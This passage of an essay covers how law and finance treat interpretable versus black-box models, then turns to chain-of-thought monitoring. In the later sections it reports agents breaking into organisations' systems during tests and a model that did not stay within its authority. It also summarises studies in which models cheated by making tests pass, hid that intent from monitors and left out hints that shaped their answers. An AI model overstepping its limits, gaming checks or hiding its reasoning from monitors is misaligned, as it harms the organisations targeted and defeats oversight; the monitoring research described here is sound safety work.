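Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.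 Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

The judges held that this amounts to a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow them. The company also can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complex. But the judges suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result.

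That suggestion helps owners of black boxes, because they can produce such a counterfactual by changing the data and running the model again, without understanding how it works. But the words "actually applied" imply that an explanation has to be faithful, which is less convenient for the owners. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting would fail this test unless the agency could explain why its real assessment came out differently.

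The ruling does not give customers a reliable way to check for themselves whether an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had recommended giving the customer the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also recommended showing her a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over a year. The Court of Justice did not adopt these disclosures as a minimum.

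An interpretable model makes the duty easier to meet. The three-rule list for predicting arrests is so short that describing every step would also give a concise explanation. A scorecard with 60 entries would still need a summary, but anyone could check the summary against the card.

### Secrecy and complexity

The ruling is stricter about models that are black boxes because their owners keep them secret. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets meant it did not have to tell the customer anything more, and an Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business secret. The judges rejected any such general rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

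A credit agency might also say that it only supplies a score and someone else makes the decision. An earlier ruling, on the German agency SCHUFA, largely removed this defence. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender or phone company "draws strongly" on it.

American courts can also force disclosure. Rudin describes a federal judge who ordered New York City's medical examiner to release the source code of software for analysing mixtures of DNA. Outsiders in that case needed access to the code rather than a simpler model. The code raised doubts about the software's accuracy, and the city eventually stopped using it. The judge later noted estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion was over 50% for samples from four or more people.

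These rights can take so long to enforce that few people would pursue them over a €10 contract. An Austrian court ruled for the phone customer in October 2019, but the city authorities refused to enforce the decision. The Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions more than five years later, in February 2025, and the Vienna court still had to apply the answers.

### What the AI Act adds

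The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their outputs and use them appropriately.

This is the closest European law comes to requiring an interpretable model, but it concerns the model's output, not the calculation behind it. Suppose a black box estimates an applicant's risk of default at 24%. A bank could interpret that figure if the developer documented that about 24 in every 100 applicants with that estimate default, and described the groups for which the model is less accurate. Courts have not yet decided whether such documentation is enough.

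Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so a bank couldn't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. Most of the Act's other duties for high-risk systems require documents and tests. IBM's list of these duties includes risk management, data quality checks, human oversight and monitoring after release.

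Lenders don't have to meet most of these duties yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

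### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes with an official commentary. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and to include all the main ones. Telling the applicant only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

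She may learn very little from an accurate letter, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. It must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

This rule allows black boxes inside an otherwise readable system. Suppose a language model rates an applicant's business plan from 1 to 10 for quality, and a scorecard adds that rating to her other points. A letter that gave "quality of business plan" as a reason would probably satisfy the rule, although nobody could say how the language model had chosen the rating.

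Some lenders are more cautious. In *CFPB circular on black-box credit models*, TruEra, which sells software for explaining models, describes one that dropped two input variables supplied by another company, an "under-banked flag" and an "economic stability indicator". Both improved the lender's predictions considerably, but nobody there understood how the supplier had calculated them. TruEra doesn't name the lender and has a commercial interest in such stories.

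### Which American credit rules still apply

The CFPB took a stricter position on complex models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It told lenders that they could not excuse a poor explanation by saying that their technology was too opaque to understand. In a note close to Rudin's own argument, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders therefore had to be able to check how accurate the approximations were, which the CFPB warned might be impossible for less interpretable models.

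The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* also includes a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use for refusals. But guidance only interprets the law. The law on giving reasons has not changed, and Regulation B contains no exception for complicated models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which supports borrowers, argues that courts can still find the reasoning in the withdrawn documents persuasive, and points out that the CFPB never called any of it mistaken.

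Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns reasons for refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still contains the requirements described above. CustomsMobile's copy of the federal code, checked on 24 August, includes a related warning that lenders can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the factor they used.

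One of the three changes, the CFPB's removal of the "effects test", could still affect which model a lender chooses. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that excluded one group far more than others, unless the lender had a good business reason for the policy and could not have used a less discriminatory alternative. This gave lenders a reason to search among equally accurate models for one that treated groups more equally, which is also one of the uses Rudin sees for the Rashomon set. Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the CFPB's new reading of the Act.

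### Advice to banks about their models

American bank supervisors have also relaxed their approach. Since 2011 they had advised banks on how to test and document their models, and in April 2026 three agencies replaced that advice. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew a 1997 document on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new advice has no separate section on credit scoring.

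The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks examine how a model works, compare its predictions with what happened and keep monitoring it. It says that complexity increases risk. But where examining the theory behind a model is impractical, it allows a bank to use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. A bank could therefore examine a black box with post-hoc methods and still follow the guidance. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with assets over $30 billion.

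The advice doesn't cover generative AI, including large language models, because the agencies consider the technology too new and fast-changing, though these models are the least understood. For now, the agencies expect banks to set their own controls for it, and they have promised to ask for public comments.

The advice also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical basis, and the AI Act isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A scorecard that bankers designed by hand could fall outside both, but an identical one that an algorithm learned from data probably wouldn't, because both sets of rules depend on where a model came from rather than on whether anyone can read it.

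### When a clinician can check the reasoning

The law rewards understandable software most clearly in medicine. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so its developer avoids the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval process. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

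A short scoring table meets this condition easily, because a doctor can add up the points herself. A black box might also meet it. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. A developer could try to provide this without making the model interpretable, but it would be harder to show that a doctor could review an individual recommendation.

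The exemption also excludes software that analyses a medical image or a signal from the patient's body, however easy the software is to follow. With the seizure score from Rudin's laboratory, neurologists read the patient's brain recordings themselves and the score only adds up their findings. Software that did just the adding would have a good case for exemption. It would no longer have one if it also read the recordings, even if it explained every step.

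### The most capable models

Legislators have taken a different approach to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to report on each new model before release and to notify the state of serious safety incidents. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims.

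Neither law requires developers to look inside their models, so a developer could comply using only behavioural tests, even though a model might recognise that it is being tested. California does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that searched a tenth of a model and announced that the model contained no mechanism for deception might therefore be taking a legal risk as well as making a scientific mistake.

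Orgad and colleagues suggest that policymakers' compliance requirements may push developers to fix problems that interpretability research reveals. For frontier models, this would probably take more specific duties than those now in place. A legislature could, for example, require developers to report which parts of a model they had examined and how. Requiring a successful result would be premature, because nobody yet knows how to recognise a complete one.

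### Public money for interpretability

Governments have so far encouraged this research more by funding it than by requiring it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a large language model produced a particular output, and that this makes such models hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the military research agency DARPA with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Science Foundation. But the plan doesn't itself provide any money.

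DARPA ran an earlier programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The new plan focuses on understanding frontier models, so it mainly supports research on large networks and offers little to people who want to replace those networks.

Smaller grants have gone to shared equipment and open research. In 2024 the National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University that lets researchers examine the internal activity of large open models without owning the computers needed to run them. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on AI alignment, including interpretability. These sums could help university groups substantially, but they would not pay for training one frontier model.

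### One refused loan under both sets of rules

The practical difference between the European and American duties is easiest to see in a single case. Suppose a lender automatically refuses an applicant who has recently missed a payment and has a high percentage of delinquent accounts. It uses this invented scoring table, with a pass mark of 60:

| Input variable | Her points | Average for applicants who only just passed | Difference |
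|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payments | 0 | 22 | −22 |
| Percentage of delinquent accounts | 5 | 17 | −12 |
| Debt compared with income | 14 | 11 | +3 |
| Length of credit history | 16 | 12 | +4 |
| Total | 35 | 62 | −27 |

An American lender would choose its reasons by finding the factors on which she fell furthest below people who only just passed, a method Regulation B's commentary approves. Its letter would give recent missed payments and delinquent accounts. A European lender would have to explain more. It could tell her which four facts it had used and how many points she received for each. It could add that with no recent missed payment she would have received 25 points instead of 0, which would have brought her total to 60 and got her the loan.

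Now suppose the lender uses a large collection of decision trees and refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 15%. Her predicted risk is 24%, compared with 10% for a typical applicant with no missed payments and few delinquent accounts. The lender's software uses Shapley values to split the 14-point difference, attributing 7 points to the missed payment and 7 to the delinquent accounts.

In the United States, this lender could send her the same letter, since the rule doesn't require a particular method for choosing reasons. But the letter would be accurate only if the software had identified the right factors. Some versions of the software's method attribute a decision partly to input variables that the model ignores. If the lender gave one of those variables as a reason, it would break the rule even though it had used a standard tool.

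In Europe, the Shapley values alone could mislead her. Suppose that either problem alone raises the risk by 4 points, while both together raise it by 14, which Shapley values split equally, 7 each. If the lender removed the missed payment and ran the model again, the risk would be 14%, and she would have got the loan. But if she saw only the Shapley values, she might subtract 7 from 24 and conclude that her risk would have been 17%, still too high for a loan. The lender should tell her the 14% result, because it comes from the model itself and is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested.

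If the missed payment turned out to be the bank's own mistake, either lender could correct the record and recalculate the score. The scoring table has a greater advantage if she disputes the rule itself. She might argue that one missed payment shouldn't take 25 points off her score when she was in hospital at the time, and an employee could see exactly what she was objecting to. With the black box, the effect of a missed payment depends on everything else in her file, so the employee would have to run many variations before he could describe the rule.

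### Which forecast fits the law better

Rudin's supporters could expect duties like these to make interpretable models easier to defend. If Molnar's forecast is right, companies will instead meet them with post-hoc explanations. Current American law fits Molnar's forecast better. A lender has to name a few factors, supervisors accept interpretability measures as a way of examining a model, and the CFPB has withdrawn its warning about unreliable approximations. Companies have sold tools for such explanations for years. When the CFPB published that warning in 2022, Zest AI's *CFPB Circular 2022-03 Reminds Law-Abiding Lenders* presented it as a reason to buy the company's technology for explaining machine-learning models.

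Lenders also have a financial reason to keep an accurate black box. FinRegLab, a research group, notes that machine-learning models can be more accurate than older ones, which lets lenders approve more borrowers who will repay and fewer who will default. It adds that some of these models are no less transparent than the older ones.

The bank with £10 billion of loans could save £5 million with slightly better predictions. Suppose it refuses 100,000 people a year, 1% of them dispute the decision, and each dispute costs £500 more to handle with a black box than with a scoring table. The extra cost would be £500,000, a tenth of the saving. Disputes would have to become ten times as common or ten times as expensive before the bank had a reason to change its model.

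A small lender with £20 million of loans could reach the opposite conclusion, because the same improvement would save it only £10,000 a year, which might not pay for an expert to check that its explanations were faithful. The calculation also changes for any lender whose data resemble the borrower dataset in TabArena, on which the interpretable model was almost as accurate as the best black boxes. For that lender, even a modest legal cost would favour the scoring table.

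Penalties could matter more than the cost of individual disputes. If a European authority fined a lender because its explanations didn't match the procedure "actually applied", other lenders would have to prove that theirs did. A lender that used a scoring table could show the authority the table, but one that used a black box would need evidence that its explanation method was faithful for each kind of applicant. Tests so far suggest that many lenders would struggle to produce that evidence.

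## Whether deployment favours opaque or readable systems

The law mostly lets organisations choose between black boxes and interpretable models, so their choice depends largely on cost, convenience and fear of expensive mistakes. Recent surveys of finance suggest that black-box systems outnumber interpretable ones, especially since language models arrived. But people still make most of the important decisions, often with the help of simple scores.

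### What financial firms run

The most useful breakdown by type of model comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Gradient boosting, the method behind LightGBM, accounted for 32% of the firms' uses of AI, and transformers for 10%. Random forests and decision trees came next, and some firms reported linear models. Black boxes therefore probably outnumbered interpretable models. However, the survey may have undercounted interpretable models, because it covered only AI and a bank may not think of a scorecard it has used for 30 years as AI.

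Only 16% of the firms surveyed, about 19, used AI to assess credit risk, according to Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*. The survey included 50 British banks, so most of them must have assessed borrowers with methods they didn't call AI.

Of the firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank attributes the partial understanding largely to models that firms had bought from others. Among firms using AI, 81% applied some explanation method and 64% used Shapley values, broadly in line with Molnar's forecast.

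The regulators published their next survey in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86% of 196 firms now use AI and that generative AI makes up 56% of their systems. In 2024, foundation models made up 17% of uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the regulators changed the questions, that a different group of firms answered, and that most of the details come from only 105 firms. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems. The share has probably risen, but these figures can't show exactly by how much.

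Firms understand their own systems much better than those they buy. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for bought ones. Yet firms bought 53% of the systems they rated most important, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts to control such systems. Even the 77% figure may overstate firms' understanding, because an engineer can know exactly how she trained a set of boosted decision trees without being able to follow how it scored a particular borrower.

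### How far language models have spread

Surveys elsewhere also find that most large financial institutions use language models. The Bank of Japan found that over 90% of the institutions it surveyed used generative AI, though most thought it needed improvement, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in a speech that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks also use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

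AI adoption is much lower among smaller firms. Wadhwa's *21% of surveyed banks, institutions implementing/developing AI* reports that only about a fifth of institutions in an Indian central bank survey were using or developing AI of any kind. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a similar figure, 21%, for British finance and property firms in early 2025, when the Bank of England's latest figure was 75%. The two British figures probably differ because the surveys reached firms of different sizes.

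Firms can also use language models without letting them make decisions. In the 2026 British survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned uses. ECB Banking Supervision (2025) found much the same in lending, where AI models advise people except on some small retail loans.

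FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking leaders in June and July 2026, and 76% of them expected AI to make credit or risk decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. Only 10% said their bank already let AI do this, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the survey.

Surveys of firms also miss the decisions people make with a chatbot at home. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest. Black boxes may be influencing these choices without any institution deciding to use them for that purpose.

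In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI inside their patient-record systems, up from 66% a year earlier, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a report from ASTP, part of the US health department. These figures are little guide to how readable the models are, because predictive AI can mean anything from logistic regression to a deep network. The hospitals mostly judged it without examining how it worked. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% checked its accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it.

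### Where interpretable models remain standard

Credit scoring is the clearest case in finance. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the ECB has proposed that linear and logistic regression for credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk AI, because these models are transparent and banks have long relied on them. If EU legislators agreed, lenders would have a new legal reason to keep using them.

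Nurses and doctors still add up many medical scores by hand. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score to notice when a patient is getting worse. A nurse gives points for seven measurements, and a total of 5 calls for an urgent review. Suppose a patient breathes 22 times a minute (2 points), has a pulse of 115 (2 points) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point), and his other measurements are normal. He scores 5, and the doctor can see which three measurements raised the score. The score needs no computer or contract with a supplier, and a new nurse can learn it quickly.

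### Why organisations buy black boxes

A language model's greatest commercial advantage is that it can do many jobs. Suppose a bank wants to automate 40 tasks involving text, and an expert would need three months to build an interpretable model for each. She would need ten years to finish, even if an interpretable model could do every task. A subscription to one language model could cover them all within weeks. This helps explain why 63% of financial firms build on outside foundation models, and 76% use OpenAI's, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*.

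Building an interpretable model takes expert time, even for a single task. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Rudin says interpretable models are much harder to train because the designer has to check the reasoning process as well as the results. Once a team has built one, though, the next can take less work. Her students adapted their mammogram network to brain recordings within a couple of months.

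Keeping a model secret also protects the seller's revenue. The American company Epic sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression, so a rival could probably have copied it from a published formula. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone published an independent test on this scale.

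Many buyers are willing to accept opacity. In the FT Longitude survey, 63% of banking leaders said they would use a black box if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable model. On some lending data, however, black boxes barely outperform explainable models. The same survey suggests that banks often adopt AI before they have controls for it. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 92% of the leaders said their bank had at least one language model outside its formal rules for AI.

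British regulators seem ready to let firms judge AI systems by their behaviour. At meetings summarised in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from banks and insurers said it was no longer workable to check the most complex systems by understanding how their inputs lead to their outputs. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA accepts that firms can't always explain complex AI in technical detail and wants them to show that customers get good results.

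But firms are weakest at the monitoring this approach depends on. The 2026 British survey found that they checked systems more thoroughly before deployment than afterwards. In the FT Longitude survey, only 19% of banks could detect drift in a model's performance in real time.

### Why readability can be worth paying for

Interpretable models are easier to debug, as Rudin found when working with a power company in New York. The company's engineers noticed that one of her models relied on the number of neutral cables, which should not have been a factor, and the cause was a flaw in the database. Debugging a language model is much harder, as Aghzal and colleagues found with their web agent. It often generated nonexistent actions because it had already committed to a plan that the website didn't allow.

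A company that can't predict what its system will tell customers may still have to pay for the system's mistakes. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, but the same reasoning could apply to thousands of customers. Air Canada's lawyers could have read every possible reply beforehand if the chatbot had used a fixed menu of questions and answers.

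The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. One underwriter told the paper that AI was too much of a black box. Insurers also worried that a mistake in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. A mistake in a popular scorecard could also affect everyone who uses it, but an insurer could examine the scorecard before setting a price.

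Staff may also ignore a system they can't question. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. Doctors in only one department consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of comparing its findings with their own, while doctors in the other two mostly overruled it or accepted it without much thought. Hospitals lose much of the value of a tool that nobody uses properly. According to the roundtables, caution among staff who check risks may delay the introduction of AI in British banks.

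Dependence on suppliers is a further drawback, though interpretable models are not the only remedy. Lagarde said that an American export-control order in June 2026 led one provider to suspend two advanced models, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' complaints that suppliers often change models at short notice. A bank can keep its own scorecard running unchanged for years, but it could do the same with a large network whose weights it had downloaded, so it needs to control the model more than it needs to understand it.

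### The agent incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most of the damaging failures of deployed AI involved bad predictions or bad advice. Then developers' own agents began to attack other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

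Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). By the end of September, OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

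These incidents made opacity a bigger problem, since a developer that can't tell what its agents will do may have to delay a product. OpenAI responded with pauses and stricter controls. The incidents haven't led developers to adopt interpretable models, because none can do the same work.

The incidents showed how useful it is to read what agents write. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Investigators could hardly have told these motives apart using only a list of the computers the agents had entered. Regulators may soon want similar evidence from banks. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover serious AI failures and near misses, and firms will have to detect near misses to report them.

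### Why written reasoning can be informative

Developers can use ordinary software or another language model to search for signs of trouble in the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. This is the most widely used and cheapest way to inspect a deployed model.

The text is informative partly because a model needs it to solve hard problems. If a network has 60 layers and each step of a calculation takes at least three of them, it can perform at most 20 consecutive steps before it produces the next word. It can look back at its earlier internal activity, but each layer can only use results from the layers below, so looking back doesn't allow more consecutive steps. To perform 100, the network has to write down intermediate results and read them again, so anyone who reads the text sees part of the calculation.

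A model can solve an easy problem without using written reasoning as memory. Claude could work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has without writing the word "spider". For such questions, any reasoning the model writes may justify an answer it has already reached. Training also rewards text that leads to good answers, whether or not that text describes the network's computation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. A bank that relied on such reasoning to learn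 why a model had refused a loan could easily miss the real cause.

The result is less worrying for complicated misbehaviour. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made the harmful part of a task hard enough that models had to reason about it in writing. The models had great difficulty hiding it from a monitor unless the researchers gave them substantial help. Written reasoning can therefore be a good way to catch a long plan, even if it is a poor explanation of a small decision.

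### The joint statement and later measurements

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called models' written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They accepted that monitors reading this reasoning would miss some misbehaviour, and wanted to use them alongside other safeguards. They also asked developers to measure how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train the model further or release it.

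Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI have since made the most extensive measurements, using 13 tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Monitors that read a model's reasoning usually did much better than those that saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and further training by trial and error did little to make models harder to monitor at the scales they studied. They also found that a developer could sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would need more computation to run.

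A good monitor can still create a lot of work. Suppose a bank's model writes 200,000 messages a day, and 20 of them involve misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 19 of the 20, but would also raise about 2,000 false alarms. The bank would need a second check before it could ask people to review the flagged messages.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than before. The finding comes from only one developer, but it concerns that developer's most capable released model, and it shows that Guan and colleagues' fairly reassuring results from 2025 can't be assumed to hold for newer systems.

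### Design choices that preserve or remove it

Developers choose what a model's graders can see during training. A grader scores the model's attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the model's reasoning and lowers the score for mentioning a plan to cheat, the model can score higher either by not cheating or by not mentioning the plan.

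Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found both the benefit of monitoring and this danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model still cheated often but mentioned it much less. They advised developers not to train directly against such a monitor, even if that leaves some reasoning unfit to show customers.

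Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes the direct pressure on it. Some indirect pressure remains because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to sound harmless in its answers may also change how it reasons. A developer could reduce this pressure by using separate networks for reasoning and answering, at extra cost.

Developers also choose whether a model reasons in text at all. Each word a model writes is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries, so it carries at most about 17 bits of information. If the model instead fed its internal activity straight back into the network, and that activity consisted of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it could pass up to 64,000 bits to the next step. People would then need the tools of mechanistic interpretability to read the intermediate steps.

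Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model solved 34% of school mathematics problems, compared with 43% when it reasoned in words, but it used about a third as many steps. On a logic task that required planning, it scored 97%, compared with 78% in words. The experiments were small, but they suggest why a developer might give up readable text, since fewer steps mean faster answers and lower running costs.

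Customers may do little to prevent such a change. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it. A bank that buys the model could therefore keep receiving plausible summaries after the model had stopped writing out its reasoning, unless the bank's contract required the developer to keep the reasoning in words and let an auditor read it.

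## What interpretability research needs to achieve by the mid-2030s

If developers stop training models to reason in words, people will have to rely on interpretability research to follow the models' reasoning. Researchers have published several lists of what the field still has to do, which suggest five achievements that would let people rely much more on explanations of large networks. A reader in 2035 could check whether each had been achieved.

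### Four research agendas

The oldest list, in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), sets out ten challenges for people who build interpretable models. Three are to find the best small decision trees, the best scoring systems and the simplest accurate additive models for tabular data. Another three are to build neural networks that reason from stored cases, to train networks whose separate parts represent separate concepts using labelled examples, and to do the same without labels. The remaining four are to plot complicated data without distorting it, build physical or causal laws into models, explore the Rashomon set (the models that are about equally accurate on the same data), and make interpretable models that learn by trial and error.

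Most of these amount to minimising

average error + C × interpretability penalty,

subject to any fixed constraints. CORELS is one example, with the number of rules as the penalty. A constraint might be that a credit score can never fall when income rises.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is the main agenda for understanding networks after training, with contributions from about 30 researchers. It divides the work into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The researchers think the first step is already a problem, because neurons and layers are not natural units and sparse autoencoders are an imperfect substitute.

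Barez and colleagues also ask whether anyone would still need to understand a model if its safety could be guaranteed another way. Orgad and colleagues want to judge research by whether it leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Even at a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submitted papers drew a complaint from at least one reviewer about a lack of practical use.

| Agenda | What it aims to explain | What it mostly leaves out |
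|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | New models built to be interpretable | Deployment and how people use the models |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Large networks after training | Whether a simpler model could replace the network |
| Barez and colleagues | Large networks, mainly for safety | Pass marks for the measures it proposes |
| Orgad and colleagues | Any deep network, if the result is useful | How much of a network people need to understand |

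All four agendas require more than a plausible explanation. Two also aim to cleanly separate the concepts inside a network. Rudin and colleagues want to do this during training, while Sharkey and colleagues want to do it afterwards.

Researchers disagree about what is holding the field back. Orgad and colleagues say it lacks evaluation standards more than it lacks methods, while Sharkey and colleagues think the methods themselves are inadequate. Which problem matters more probably depends on the purpose. A company that wants to detect harmful requests can already train a probe and mostly needs to test it properly, but one that wants to rule out hidden objectives needs a better way to split a network into parts.

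### Benchmarks with known answers

Three teams proposed different explanations of how neural networks trained to combine permutations work. They could have resolved the disagreement quickly if somebody had already known how the networks worked. A good benchmark would therefore use networks whose workings the examiners know but the researchers don't.

One way to make such a network is to write a short program and convert it directly into weights. Another is to train an ordinary network to follow chosen steps. For example, to make a network add three numbers by first adding two of them, the trainers choose a part of the network to hold the sum of the first two numbers. They run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, replace that part's values in the first run with its values from the second, and train the network to answer 12, which is (4 + 5) + 3. After enough training of this kind, that part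 should hold the sum.

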